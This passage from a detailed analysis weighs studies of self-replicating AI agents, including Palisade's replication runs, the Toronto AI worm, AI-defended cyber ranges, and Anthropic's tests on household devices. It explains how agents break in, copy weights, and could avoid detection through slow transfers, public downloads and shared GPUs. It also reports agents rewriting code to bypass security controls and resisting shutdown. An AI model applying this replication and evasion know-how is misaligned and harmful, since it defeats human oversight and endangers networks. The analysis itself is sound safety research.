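If O'Reilly is right that the study needed nothing new, that is a reason to worry more about the capability. A small research group got the result with public models and ordinary tools, so many other people could repeat it, including some who would not publish what they did. Criminals would find it harder to repeat a result that depended on a secret model or years of specialist work.

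### Watkins and Casanova-Mazet: a worm with a planner

Watkins, the consultancy's AI chief, and Casanova-Mazet, the business school's head of innovation, both work on how organisations use AI. Their views on the technology are therefore informed, but neither has O'Reilly's experience of breaking into protected networks.

Watkins told Live Science that Palisade had shown an AI agent carrying out "fairly standard cybersecurity intrusion tasks" one after another, and that anyone who had studied malware would recognise the mechanism. Casanova-Mazet called it "a worm with a planner attached, not consciousness scaling".

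The second half of that phrase rebuts a claim Palisade did not make. Air and colleagues never suggest that the models are conscious, and Ladish does not think that current models consistently want to survive. He attributes the models' resistance to shutdown in Palisade's earlier experiments mainly to a strong drive to finish tasks. Casanova-Mazet's remark is more useful for correcting readers who imagine a digital creature.

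The first half is accurate, but it need not be reassuring. Unlike WannaCry, this kind of worm has a planner that can search for another way in when defenders fix one flaw. In Palisade's run across four countries, Qwen3.6-27B exploited three different flaws with no attack code in its instructions.

Both men took the study more seriously than the word "familiar" might suggest. Casanova-Mazet called the trajectory "genuinely new", citing the one-year rise in success rates for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Watkins called the research a warning about where existing threats are heading as agents gain more tools and autonomy. He considers criminals with AI agents a more realistic near-term danger than a rogue model. Palisade also bases much of its case on the trend, so their position is closer to Palisade's than the headline about not panicking implied.

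### How much the one-year trend shows

Casanova-Mazet's figures come from the paper, so his agreement adds no separate evidence of a trend. The paper's records for three releases of Claude Opus show where the improvement came from. The counts exclude refusals.

| Model | Released | Runs | Took full control | Copied the weights | Started the server | Copy answered requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
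| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 36 | 36 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 37 | 37 | 32 | 26 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 34 | 29 |

The success rate rose from 6 to 16 percent in the first six months, a difference small enough to be chance, and then to 81 percent in the next three. Yet Opus 4.5 had improved a great deal on Opus 4. It copied the weights in 32 runs, compared with 8 for Opus 4, and usually started the server, but the server rarely responded. The success rate didn't reflect most of this progress, because a run counts as a success only if every step works.

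The same arithmetic explains the sudden jump, because a single weak step had been holding Opus 4.5 back. Once it had started a server, Opus 4.5 got an answer 23 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent for Opus 4.6. If Opus 4.5 had matched Opus 4.6 on that step and stayed the same on the others, its overall rate would have been about 60 percent instead of 16.

This supports Palisade's warning in one respect. A low success rate on a long task is poor evidence that the rate will stay low, because one improvement can make a model's other skills useful. Self-replication became reliable three months after Opus 4.5 failed in five runs out of six, though someone who saw those failures might reasonably have expected it to take years.

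The trend is much weaker evidence about well-defended networks, because the target was too easy to show whether Claude's hacking had improved. The study did record better hacking from one version to the next among the smaller Qwen models, which anyone can download. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B took full control of the target in 9 of 25 runs. Its successor, with the same number of parameters, did so in 25 of 31, a difference too large to be luck. The successor also produced 4 working copies and the older model none, though numbers that small could be chance.

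It is harder to measure how closely open-weight models follow the leading ones. Qwen3.6-27B scored 33 percent, above Opus 4.5's 16 percent but far below Opus 4.6's score. Taken at face value, this puts it a few months behind Anthropic's models, but Qwen had an easier task, so the true gap in skill could well be larger. Palisade ran the Claude and GPT models partly to estimate what open-weight models will be able to do as they catch up. That is a sensible use of the results if open-weight models do catch up on this kind of work.

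Results from two other groups are consistent with Palisade's figures. By 2025, the AI Security Institute had already recorded a steep rise in performance on its own replication tests, which used different tasks and staff. In June 2026, Guan and colleagues reported that their worm, using an open-weight model that fits on one GPU, copied its agent software to an average of 20 of 33 machines in a week. Earlier evaluations had judged models of that size too weak to be a serious threat. Guan and colleagues attribute much of the difference to their harness, which supplied technical knowledge that the model lacked. Better harnesses could therefore speed up progress even if the models did not improve, an effect that Palisade's comparison between models does not measure.

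The Toronto result also drew a more urgent response from David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who had not worked on it. He called it a "wake-up call" in Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*. Most of the worm's creators are at his university, so he is less of an outsider than O'Reilly was to Palisade. But the Toronto test used a much more varied network, which removed one of the reasons O'Reilly and Woźniak had given for staying calm.

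### Common ground and remaining disputes

The three readings agree on more than the coverage suggested. None of the four outside experts disputed that the models did what Palisade reported, and Palisade agrees that the targets were easy. Ladish told Labenz that the study was "entirely a capability test", so everyone accepts that the models were following instructions.

Some of the apparent conflict arises because the three were answering different questions. O'Reilly and Woźniak were judging whether this experiment should worry someone who runs a company's network in 2026. Ladish was describing what could happen when AI systems are much better at hacking and have goals of their own. Someone could consistently think that a company's security team can ignore the paper this year and that governments should prepare for the possibility Ladish described.

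O'Reilly and Palisade still disagree about how closely the test resembles real networks. O'Reilly compared the test environments to "soft jelly", while Palisade expects improvements in AI hacking to make up for stronger defenses. They also disagree about whether a model's size would prevent it from spreading. O'Reilly thinks that sending 100 gigabytes across a company's network would give the attacker away, and Palisade replies that capable models are getting smaller.

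The commentators also differ over who would start an outbreak. Watkins worries mainly about criminals, and Ladish about an AI acting on its own, though his organisation's paper covers both. Finally, they disagree about timing. Ladish says we are rapidly approaching the point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI, but gives no year. Watkins considers self-replication less urgent "for now" than ordinary cybercrime, but doesn't say how long that will last.

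## Whether weak test machines say anything about real networks

O'Reilly and Woźniak both doubted that the study's success rates would carry over to real networks. O'Reilly told the Guardian that Palisade had tested its agents in environments that were "like soft jelly". Woźniak pointed out that the researchers had planted the flaws themselves, and that these were easier to exploit than the flaws in the intranet of a bank or other company. Real companies also monitor their networks and have several layers of defense.

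Palisade accepts that its targets were weak and undefended, so the dispute is over what its results show about real networks. The overall success rate is the break-in rate multiplied by the rate of getting a copy working afterwards. For Claude Opus 4.6, that second rate was 83 percent and the overall rate was 81 percent. If the model could break into only 5 percent of real servers, and everything after the break-in went as it did in the test, its overall rate would drop to about 4 percent. O'Reilly and Woźniak are right that readers can infer almost nothing about a typical company from the headline figure.

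A low success rate would not necessarily stop a worm, because a worm can try many machines. If one server in a hundred were as weak as Palisade's, and an agent succeeded against a third of those, each copy would have to try about 300 servers to produce one more, even if all of them had GPUs. Monitoring is the most important part of the objection, because whether a copy could try that many servers depends largely on whether anyone noticed and stopped it.

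### Palisade's reply

Air and colleagues anticipated much of this in their paper, where they argue that their four kinds of flaw are common in practice and come from the OWASP Top 10, a standard list of web security risks. This is true, but Woźniak's complaint was about difficulty, and flaws of the same kind can differ greatly in how hard they are to find and exploit.

The paper cites the security company AISLE to support its argument that AI hacking skill is advancing anyway. AISLE found that open-weight models could match the leading models on some hacking tasks. That is a reason to expect future agents to cope with harder targets, but it doesn't show that the agents Palisade tested could have done so.

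Their best point is that the study is mainly about what happens after a break-in, and that copying and starting a model takes much the same work whether the agent got in through an easy flaw or a hard one. But this reply doesn't address monitoring. Companies use much of their security software to catch intruders who are already inside, and the 83 percent figure comes from machines that nobody was monitoring.

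In a separate discussion of detection, Air and colleagues accept that a replicating agent leaves visible signs, such as large file transfers and unusual GPU use, but they give several reasons why defenders might miss them. Their agents transferred the files in different ways and set up each copy differently, which left no fixed pattern to search for. Companies with GPUs also move models around and start inference servers as part of their normal work. This second reason is persuasive because a worm of this kind would target those companies.

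Palisade also compares the 30 to 60 minutes that each replication takes with the 10 days that companies take to detect an intrusion, a median reported by the security firm Mandiant. This comparison is weaker because Mandiant's figure leaves out attacks that defenses blocked at the start, and many of the intruders it covers were trying hard to stay hidden. Palisade did not test whether its agents could hide.

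### The Toronto worm

The closest later test is the worm study that Guan and colleagues published in June 2026. They built an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, including Linux and Windows servers and small internet-connected devices. They released the worm on it 15 times, for seven days each. Every run began from a single machine, and the worm had no advance information about the network's layout or flaws.

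The researchers planted these flaws too, but they chose ones that affect real companies. Some were published software flaws that attackers had already used, including the one behind WannaCry, and others were common mistakes such as default passwords. Woźniak's point that the flaws were planted still applies, but it is harder to argue that they were easier to exploit than real ones. Some were years old, and a well-run bank would have fixed many of them.

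On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 vulnerabilities, gained administrator control of 23.1 machines and started a replica on 20.4 of them, or 62 percent of the 33-machine network. The paper also says the worm exploited 73.8 percent of the network, but that figure is 23.1 divided by the 31.3 vulnerabilities, and the correct share is 70 percent. TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt* repeated 73.8 percent as a share of the network. The Hacker News (2026) came closer by calling it roughly three-quarters of the machines the worm had actively targeted.

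The worm succeeded mainly by retrying. Only 44 percent of its attempts to exploit a machine worked, and most of the failures came from mistakes in the attack code it wrote. When one copy failed, others tried the same machine again. If every attempt had an independent 44 percent chance, at least one of three attempts would succeed 82 percent of the time. The real attempts weren't independent, since some machines were much harder to exploit than others, but the calculation shows how much the worm gained from being able to fail without consequences. On a monitored network, each failure would also give defenders a chance to notice the worm.

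The team also tested the worm on three machines with newly published flaws. The flaws had become public in April and May 2026, after the model's training ended, and the worm could read published information about them. It took full control in 41 of 67 attempts. On two of the three machines, it needed only one document with publicly available instructions. The worm did not discover these flaws, but it could use them before many companies would have installed a patch. This is relevant to the objection that the test machines were weak, because a secure network may become vulnerable when a new flaw is published.

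The test network was still artificial in many ways. Every machine had at least one exploitable flaw, whereas on a real network the worm would have had to search for weak machines among secure ones. Every machine could also reach every other. Guan and colleagues say on their laboratory's website that even basic segmentation (dividing a network into parts with limited access between them) would substantially limit the worm's reach. The network had no antivirus program, active firewall or software to detect intruders on individual machines, and nobody was defending it.

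Guan and colleagues also added tools to the harness that handled most of the work of installing the worm's software on a new machine, because the model kept making errors when it tried. With these tools, the model started a replica on 88 percent of the machines it had exploited. Palisade's agents managed the installation with ordinary commands, so their study is better evidence of what models can do without specialised help. The tools matter less for judging the threat, because a capable criminal group could write its own.

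The worm was slow, taking about five days to reach half the network, and it left consistent traces that monitoring software could look for. But the researchers had given it no means of hiding, to limit the risk of misuse, and a real attacker would have no such reason to hold back. Several times, the agent rewrote its own code to get around local security controls without being told to. This suggests it could adapt to some defenses, though it faced very few.

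### Reactions to the Toronto study

Outside experts raised much the same objection as O'Reilly had in May. Live Science's *'You can't patch your way out of it'* quoted Michael Agee, who teaches information technology at Trinity Washington University, calling the network a "target-rich test environment". Agee thought the attack might not work reliably even on a minimally defended company network, and that basic monitoring could flag some of the worm's activity. Bob Hutchins, who teaches AI strategy at Lipscomb University, said the idea of a worm that could target almost any device was "technically correct and emotionally misleading".

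Tom Vazdar, a professor of AI and cybersecurity at the Open Institute of Technology, was more alarmed. He told Live Science that if defenders patch one security hole, the worm finds another. It can only do so if another hole exists, and every machine on the Toronto network had at least one by design.

Two security chiefs interviewed by TechTarget disagreed, in effect, about whether the messiness of real networks helps attackers. Trevor Horwitz of TrustNet said that inconsistent configurations and legacy systems make it harder for a worm to spread on real networks than in a laboratory. Mike Wilkes of Aikido Security mentioned legacy systems as one of the places where large companies tend to be weak. Both could be right, since an unfamiliar old system might confuse an agent that writes faulty code, but it might also have a flaw that its owners have forgotten about. Wilkes advised security chiefs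 to take the study seriously without panicking.

David Lie, the Toronto professor who described the study as a wake-up call, told Scientific American that AI could also help fix the weaknesses that such a worm exploits. Researchers had already begun testing AI agents as defenders.

### AI agents against defended networks

The most direct evidence on whether defenses work comes from cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for security training and testing. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran an AI attacker on the same networks with and without an AI defender. On a range built for military exercises, the attacker took over all 16 machines without a defender and none with one. On a range modelled on a company, the defender cut the number of captured machines by 45 percent and slowed the attacker to a third of its speed.

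These results support O'Reilly, but they also show that noticing an attack is not enough to stop it. When the researchers had a smaller model defend the company network, it detected the attacker ten times faster than the larger model had, but then failed to change the passwords and locked itself out. The attacker captured 11 of 13 machines, the same number as with no defender.

In June, an overlapping team gave the AI defenders ordinary security software (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026, *Synthetic APTs*). The attacker was Claude Opus 4.6, the model with the highest success rate in Palisade's study. The defenders had a 30-minute head start to secure the network. The attacker still broke into the company network in all 10 runs, capturing between 2 and 12 machines. In 8 of those runs, it took over the defenders' tool for managing computers and used it to control the captured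 machines. On the military network, all 10 runs ended in a successful defense or a stalemate.

O'Reilly's objection therefore holds for one of these networks and not the other, even though both had security software and an active defender. Time may explain part of the difference. Each run lasted about six hours, and Balassone and colleagues report that in earlier work an unopposed attacker needed about 48 hours to take over a military range, compared with 4 for a company range. They think longer runs would have ended the same way, because the attackers on the military network had run out of options and were repeating themselves. Alias Robotics, the lead organisation in both studies, makes the smaller defending model, so it has a commercial interest in AI defense. The ten failures on the company network are more convincing because they go against that interest.

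Simulated networks still contain weaknesses that somebody designed. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) avoided this by testing agents on a copy of its own research platform, which had the same defenses as the real one. According to AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, the agents began with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach other people's data. One model found a way to do it in five linked steps, for less than £150. The weakness was real, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

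The exercise also tested the claim that basic monitoring would detect an agent. A basic commercial alert system flagged none of the autonomous agents' activity as a security event, while a more advanced one flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to obtain login credentials. Agee's confidence in basic monitoring looks too high in this case, though a worm that scans a whole network would produce more detectable activity than an agent working inside one platform. The agents also started with legitimate access, which an outside attacker would first have to get.

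Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues describe an earlier penetration test on a live university network of 8,000 machines, in which ARTEMIS, a system of several AI agents, outperformed 9 of 10 human participants. Nobody had weakened the network for the test. The result supports Palisade's expectation about hacking skill, but it provides no evidence about replication because ARTEMIS did not have to copy itself.

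Tests of newer models have strengthened the evidence that AI hacking skill is advancing. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports tests on current software and devices with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On evasion tasks, however, the two models scored 52 and 51 percent. If that pattern is general, agents are improving faster at breaking in than at avoiding detection, and monitoring will matter more as other defenses become easier to beat.

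Irregular also found that the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) sounds more alarming. It states that, with the right tools and access, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many well-protected systems". Both statements can be true, because a company can protect its systems well without hardening them fully. Most companies' networks probably have that level of protection or less.

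GPT-6 Astra couldn't power a worm of the kind Palisade built unless somebody stole its weights, so its results matter here as a sign of what open-weight models may do later. The AI Security Institute estimated in 2025 that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading ones in hacking, and its later tests found smaller gaps. The institute cautioned that those tests could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would match the more recent gains by Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

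### A test that would settle the point

Each of these studies supplies something that the others lack.

| Study | Flaws | Defenses | Tested copying the model to captured machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air and colleagues | Planted | None | Yes |
| Guan and colleagues | Planted, many taken from real attacks | Logging, but no active defense | Yes, in a separate test |
| Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues | Built into the simulated networks | AI defender | No |
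| Balassone and colleagues | Built into the simulated networks | Security software and AI defender | No |
| AISI | Real | The institute's normal monitoring | No |

None of these tests combined real flaws, active defenders and a model that had to copy itself. A decisive test would combine all three on isolated replicas of several companies' networks, from well-run to neglected, because a worm could spread through the weak ones alone. The replicas would keep the flaws the original machines had when the researchers copied them. A security team would respond as it normally does, without knowing when the attack would begin. The researchers would run the worm both with and without instructions to hide, and repeat each run with the defenses switched off for comparison.

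The most useful result would be the average number of new working copies that each copy makes before defenders remove it. The worm spreads if that average is above one, even if most of its attacks fail, and dies out despite some successes if the average is below one. Palisade's 81 percent is a success rate for single attempts, so it isn't enough to calculate this average.

The AI Security Institute plans to test models on defended networks. Claude Mythos Preview completed both of the institute's existing cyber ranges, one in 6 of 10 attempts and the other in 3 of 10, but the institute describes these as small, undefended networks where the attacker already has access. It therefore could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended systems. The planned ranges will include active monitoring, software that detects intruders on individual machines, and staff or systems that respond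 in real time. To test self-replication on them, the institute would also have to make the agents carry an open-weight model with them.

Using Palisade's published code, another group could already take an easier first step by rebuilding the test machines, installing ordinary security software on them and running the same agents again. The flaws would still be easy to exploit, but the results would show how much of the 83 percent success rate after a break-in depended on the lack of monitoring.

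## Whether a model's size would stop it spreading

A model's size partly determines how many new copies each copy makes before defenders remove it. A large file takes time to send, and somebody may notice the transfer. The new machine also needs enough memory and a fast enough chip to run the model. Either obstacle can exist without the other.

The coverage tended to merge the question of whether anyone would notice a model being transferred with the question of whether the next computer could run it. Landymore applies O'Reilly's remark about the noise of sending 100 gigabytes to "AIs like GPT-5.4 and Claude Mythos", but no such model was transferred in the study. O'Reilly's figure is close to the size of the Qwen model that Palisade's agents installed, which was 119 gigabytes. O'Reilly was also talking about what a company's security team would notice, and a team might miss the transfer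 of a model that the next computer could not run.

### How long a copy takes to send

Network speeds are measured in bits, and a byte is eight bits, so the 119-gigabyte file is 952 gigabits. It takes about 16 minutes to send at 1 gigabit per second, a common speed inside a company, and about 2.6 hours at 100 megabits per second. Real transfers take somewhat longer because other traffic shares the connection.

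A model's file size is roughly its number of parameters times the number of bits used to store each one. Developers usually release models at 16 bits per parameter. Rounding each parameter to 8 or 4 bits shrinks the file to a half or a quarter of that size but makes the model somewhat less accurate. A model with 27 billion parameters takes up about 54 gigabytes at 16 bits and, in theory, about 14 at 4 bits, though real 4-bit files are a little larger. Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond* gives about 17 gigabytes for a later release of the 27B model that Palisade tested. Palisade's larger Qwen model has 122 billion parameters in 119 gigabytes, so the agents must already have been moving a version with about 8 bits per parameter.

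Smaller models are even easier to move. *We installed Alibaba's 9-billion-parameter qwen3.5-9b AI on a USB hard drive* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Qwen3.5-9B took up about 19 gigabytes. A developer has since shrunk the model to about 4.8 gigabytes to fit on an old games console, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jailbroken PS4 runs 9-billion-parameter AI model*. By contrast, GLM-5.2, one of the largest open-weight models, takes up more than a terabyte.

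| Model | File size | Time at 1 gigabit per second | Time at 100 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (744 billion parameters) | Over 1,000 GB | Over 2.2 hours | Over 22 hours |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, as Palisade's agents copied it | 119 GB | 16 minutes | 2.6 hours |
| A 27B model at 16 bits | 54 GB | 7 minutes | 1.2 hours |
| A 27B model at 4 bits | 17 GB | 2 minutes | 23 minutes |
| Qwen3.5-9B at 16 bits | 19 GB | 2.5 minutes | 25 minutes |
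| Qwen3.5-9B, shrunk for the console | 4.8 GB | 39 seconds | 6 minutes |

Air and colleagues say a whole replication took 30 to 60 minutes, so the connections between their machines must have been much faster than 100 megabits per second. On a slower connection, sending the larger Qwen model would take longer than all the other steps combined.

Size caused some failures in the study even though nobody was trying to stop the agents. When a second agent took over the copying and failed, it had usually run out of room for text or the transfer had timed out. Across the three targets, the larger Qwen model's second agents found the model files in 85 runs but copied them to the new machine in only 47. Claude Opus 4.6 moved the same files in all 35 runs in which it found them, so a more skilled agent can cope with files this big.

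### Whether anyone would notice

O'Reilly told the Guardian that for a skilled attacker, sending 100 gigabytes to every new host would be "like walking through a fine china store swinging around a ball and chain". The length of the transfer is weak evidence for or against his claim, because a faster network would move the same 119 gigabytes in fewer minutes without making the transfer less conspicuous.

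A slower transfer can be harder to spot. If an agent spread the 119 gigabytes over ten days, it would need only about 1.1 megabits per second, about as much as a low-resolution video stream. Software that looks for sudden bursts of traffic might miss this, though software that adds up each machine's traffic would still show an extra 12 gigabytes a day. The worm would also spread far more slowly, since each copy would take ten days instead of an hour. O'Reilly's objection is therefore a reason to doubt that a worm could spread quickly without being noticed, but a slow worm might still spread.

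A model's size also gives defenders time to react. Ordinary malware is often small enough to transfer in about a second. The larger Qwen model takes 16 minutes even on a fast connection, and a rule that blocked any unexpected transfer after 5 gigabytes would stop it after 40 seconds.

Such a rule works only where large transfers are unusual. Air and colleagues reply that large transfers are routine at companies with GPUs. If so, the two objections about size partly cancel out, because a worm that needs GPUs will mostly travel between such companies.

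This reply is good but incomplete. Companies usually move models from known storage to known servers, so a web server sending one to an unfamiliar address would look odd whatever the model's size. The new copy also needs GPUs to run. The larger Qwen model needs two H100s, which together rent for 5 to 8 dollars an hour, so their owner has a financial reason to check how they are being used.

Some agents downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public library of models, instead of sending the file from one hacked machine to another. Palisade had not suggested this, and Opus 4.6 did it most often. The traffic then comes from a site that AI developers use every day, but the same 119 gigabytes still enter the company's network, usually at the boundary with the internet, where many companies watch most closely. The worm would also depend on Hugging Face, which could withdraw the file or block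 the requests. The method works only for published models, so a stolen copy of Claude could not spread this way unless the thief first put it online.

O'Reilly also pictures every hacked machine receiving the model, but machines with GPUs can run it for weaker ones. In *Import AI 467*, Clark describes how the Toronto worm can use the GPUs of computers it has taken over. The weaker machines then need only a small program and a connection, so there is much less traffic to notice. But defenders who found one GPU machine could disable every machine that relied on it.

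### Thirty minutes against ten days

Palisade compares the 30 to 60 minutes each copy takes with a median detection time of 10 days to argue that defenders would be too slow. The 10-day figure comes from Mandiant's 2024 report, so it was about two years old when Palisade used it.

As a rough calculation, suppose each attempt takes 45 minutes and every copy always has another target of the kind Palisade built. Each copy of a worm using Qwen3.6-27B, which succeeds one time in three, would make a new copy about every two and a quarter hours. With the larger Qwen model, which succeeds 19 percent of the time, it would take about four hours. For the worm to die out, defenders would have to remove the typical copy faster than that. Even if the noise cut detection time to a fiftieth of Mandiant's figure, or nearly five hours, both worms would keep spreading.

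The calculation overstates how fast the worm would spread, because suitable targets are rare. If each copy needed a week to find one, defenders would have more than a week to remove that copy before it spread.

Mandiant's median is also for a single intrusion, and if a worm were inside 100 companies, any one of them could discover it. If each company's chance of noticing stays constant over time, and half of them notice within ten days, there is an even chance that at least one of the 100 will notice within about two and a half hours. That company could warn the rest, although they would still have to find and remove their own copies.

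Air and colleagues worded their claim more carefully than the comparison suggests. They say the copies would multiply faster than "manual incident response" could handle, which is reasonable for an attack that takes less than an hour. But security software can block a machine automatically within seconds.

### Finding a machine that can run the model

A computer that runs a model needs memory for the weights and for the text the model is processing. An H100 GPU has 80 gigabytes, so each copy of the larger Qwen model needed two. Each smaller Qwen model ran on a single A100, an older data-centre GPU, also with 80 gigabytes. Few computers on the internet have either GPU.

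Ladish told The Cognitive Revolution that this leaves the agent with a "search problem". He said it would have to find one of a few million suitable computers among billions.

The estimate that a copy would have to try about 300 servers to make another assumed that all of them had GPUs. Roughly one in a thousand does, which would raise the number to about 300,000 for an agent that searches at random.

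Ladish's answer therefore depends on the agent searching more cleverly by targeting software developers. He points out that human attackers have already reached many developers at once by tampering with software the developers all use. A hacked laptop wouldn't need its own GPU if it held the keys to an account on a machine that had one. This is plausible, since human criminals do it, but Palisade didn't test it.

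The search also gets easier as capable models get smaller. In Palisade's tests, the 27B Qwen model succeeded 33 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for the older model with 122 billion parameters. That gap could be chance, and the two models used different harnesses, but there is no sign that the smaller model was worse at the task. Stored at 4 bits per parameter, the 27B model would fit on an expensive gaming graphics card.

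Air and colleagues go further and conclude that Qwen3.6-27B "runs on consumer-grade hardware". They cite the research group Epoch AI's estimate of how large a model such hardware can hold, but ran their own experiments only on data-centre GPUs. Nobody can tell from their results how often a compressed version would succeed.

People who run these models at home report mixed experiences. Hackaday's *LLM Moats Quickly Evaporating* (2026) describes tests in which many compressed versions of the 27B Qwen models ran in 32 gigabytes of memory or less. The most heavily compressed version fitted easily in 16 gigabytes, but its results were uneven. Ladish said Palisade's models would run even on a Mac mini, a small desktop computer, though slowly.

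A model that fits into memory may still run slowly. Tom's Hardware ran the 4-bit model on an RTX 5090, a top gaming card with 32 gigabytes of memory, and one widely used inference program took about half an hour to begin answering a very long input. The reviewers suspected a fault in the software, so a different program might do much better. Long inputs matter because an agent has to keep track of the commands it has run and their results.

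The games console shows the same difficulty. Qwen3.5-9B ran on a PlayStation 4, released in 2013, at 31 to 39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, which is fast enough for conversation. To fit it into 8 gigabytes of memory, the developer limited it to about 16,000 tokens of text at a time, though it was built for 256,000. Palisade had to split its Qwen runs between two agents because the whole job could exceed even a much larger limit. A machine that can run a chatbot may therefore be unable to run an agent that hacks other machines and copies itself. The console also needed software that a skilled programmer had written specifically for its chip.

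For the largest models, the hardware objection is still strong. Even at 4 bits, GLM-5.2 would take up about 372 gigabytes, so it would need at least five H100s in machines connected closely enough to work together. Air and colleagues accept that the most capable rogue AIs would face this barrier. They suggest that such an AI might get around it by training a smaller model to imitate it, or by using a different model altogether. In either case, the model that spread would be less capable than the original, at least at first.

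### Anthropic's tests on cheap devices

In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman, of the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, published experiments on whether an AI could spread without data-centre GPUs. They looked at household devices connected to the internet, such as smart ovens and cheap Android TV boxes. These devices have little computing power, but they are very numerous and most have poor security.

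Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* describes three main tests. In one, Qwen3.5-9B had to get an inference server running on nine types of hardware and succeeded on eight. This is good evidence that a small model can adapt to unfamiliar machines, but weaker evidence about cheap ones, because the nine types included a Google data-centre chip, an AMD data-centre GPU and a PC with an RTX 4090.

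In another test, the researchers ran a single model, Gemma4-26B-A4B, across 15 connected TV boxes that cost about 55 dollars each. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second, so a 1,000-token reply would take about 43 minutes. The console had run its smaller model roughly 80 to 100 times faster.

An agent writes a lot of text while it works out how to set up a new machine. Anthropic estimates that at the speeds it measured on the boxes, setting up an inference server would take 71 to 150 hours with Gemma and 28 to 51 hours with Qwen3.5-9B. Zhou and Freeman therefore expect such a worm to take days to double in number. Even these estimates may be optimistic, because the 15 boxes shared a local network, which made them considerably faster, and each had 4 gigabytes of memory, which Tom's Hardware calls a relative luxury for devices this cheap. Few homes have 15 of them, so a real worm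 would have to link boxes in different homes over slower connections.

In the third test, which was about spreading, the researchers set up eight emulated Android devices on Google's cloud servers, each with a debugging connection left open without a password. GLM-5.2 spread across all eight in four of five trials and reached seven in the other. It ran on a separate server, because the emulated devices couldn't handle a model that size, and installed the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on each one instead of a copy of itself.

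### How much power a fleet of TV boxes would have

Anthropic also estimated what a very large worm of this kind could do, using the example of Kimwolf, a network that had more than two million hacked devices at its peak. If each group of 15 devices shared one copy of Gemma, a network that size would run about 133,000 copies. Their combined output would match that of only about 40 H100s.

Tom's Hardware found this unimpressive, and the prices in Palisade's paper support that view. Two H100s rent for 5 to 8 dollars an hour, so 40 would cost 100 to 160 dollars an hour. A criminal who only wanted computing power would have no reason to hack two million TV boxes. The hacked network would appeal to a rogue AI, or to somebody who wanted a worm to last, because no company could switch all of it off.

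Another of the magazine's calculations makes the spread look slower than it would be. The magazine estimates that infecting two million devices would take around 6,300 "agent-years", even at 28 hours each. That figure adds up the work of all the copies, which would be working at the same time. If the number of infected devices doubled every 28 hours, it would pass two million after 21 doublings, or about 25 days. Real growth would be slower, because attempts fail and owners unplug their devices.

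The slow set-up might also matter less after the first success. Zhou and Freeman write that agents are becoming better at "passing on their adaptations to future copies of themselves", as quoted in NDTV's *Could AI Infect Your Smart TV?*. A copy that has spent two days working out how to run on one kind of TV box could save the steps, and later copies could repeat them on identical boxes. Tom's Hardware mentions a similar hybrid, in which ordinary code does the routine work and the model handles anything unexpected.

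Such a worm would be faster but easier to stop than other AI worms, because copies that all follow the same saved steps leave the same traces, which defenders can search for. It would also look more like existing malware, which has been taking over household devices for years. In *What Happens When AI Starts Self-Replicating?*, a feature for Engadget, Bonifacic (2026) likewise presents the threat as less novel than it seems. The worm would still be new in its ability to deal with a device its makers had never seen.

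The noise objection also applies to weak devices. Tom's Hardware points out that sending files of several gigabytes, and keeping 15 machines in constant contact while they share a model, would create a lot of traffic. A TV box normally receives video and sends very little, so heavy traffic in both directions would stand out to an internet provider that looked for it. But unlike the network in O'Reilly's example, most home networks have nobody watching them.

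### Why this is not yet a small model copying itself

Zhou and Freeman write that GLM-5.2 and stronger models are "capable of end to end replication" in simplified tests. By the Fudan researchers' definition, GLM-5.2 had not copied itself, though a reader could easily take the phrase to mean that it had. The Claude and GPT models in Palisade's study had not copied themselves either, but they installed a Qwen model that had hacked a machine and copied itself in other runs. Anthropic's test gave no evidence that Llama 3.1 8B could do this. If somebody had turned off the server running GLM-5.2, the eight devices would still have had a working model, but probably not one that could spread further.

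Tom's Hardware makes this its main criticism. The small models could set up inference, and the large one could direct the spread, but no model did both on hardware that could hold it. None of the other open-weight models Anthropic tested completed the sequence unless GLM-5.2 directed it. The researchers had given these models a way to ask a larger model for help, but the models failed to use it effectively.

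Anthropic acknowledges this gap. Zhou and Freeman say that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer can complete many of the steps but make mistakes when combining them. They write that "we don't yet have a full rogue replicator", but they expect small models to catch up soon.

News coverage dropped some of that caution. *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says that small models "could complete the many steps needed for replication", which sounds as if they could complete every step. The next sentence explains that the models struggled with the whole sequence, and the report later mentions that Anthropic had removed some security steps. It does not say that GLM-5.2 installed a different model.

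Anthropic's result seems to conflict with Palisade's, because Qwen3.6-27B has fewer than 30 billion parameters and copied itself in a third of the runs in which it cooperated. The results probably differ because the tasks did, and a model can be good enough for one task but not the other. Palisade's model had to break in, but it then found a computer with a data-centre GPU, plenty of disk space and an operating system that standard inference software runs on. It could also hand the copying to a second agent. Anthropic's models had a way in from the start, but they had to get a model working on emulated Android devices and repeat the process across a network.

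Neither study covers gaming PCs, where a model's size may matter least. A gaming PC with 24 or 32 gigabytes of graphics memory can hold a 4-bit version of the model that replicated itself in Palisade's test. The file is about 17 gigabytes, smaller than many video games, so a home user might not notice the download. Gaming PCs are also far more common than servers with H100s, but they rarely run web applications like the ones Palisade's agents broke into, so a worm would need another way in. Palisade could reuse its existing setup for a first test, running the 4-bit model on gaming cards and counting how many copies can still make another.

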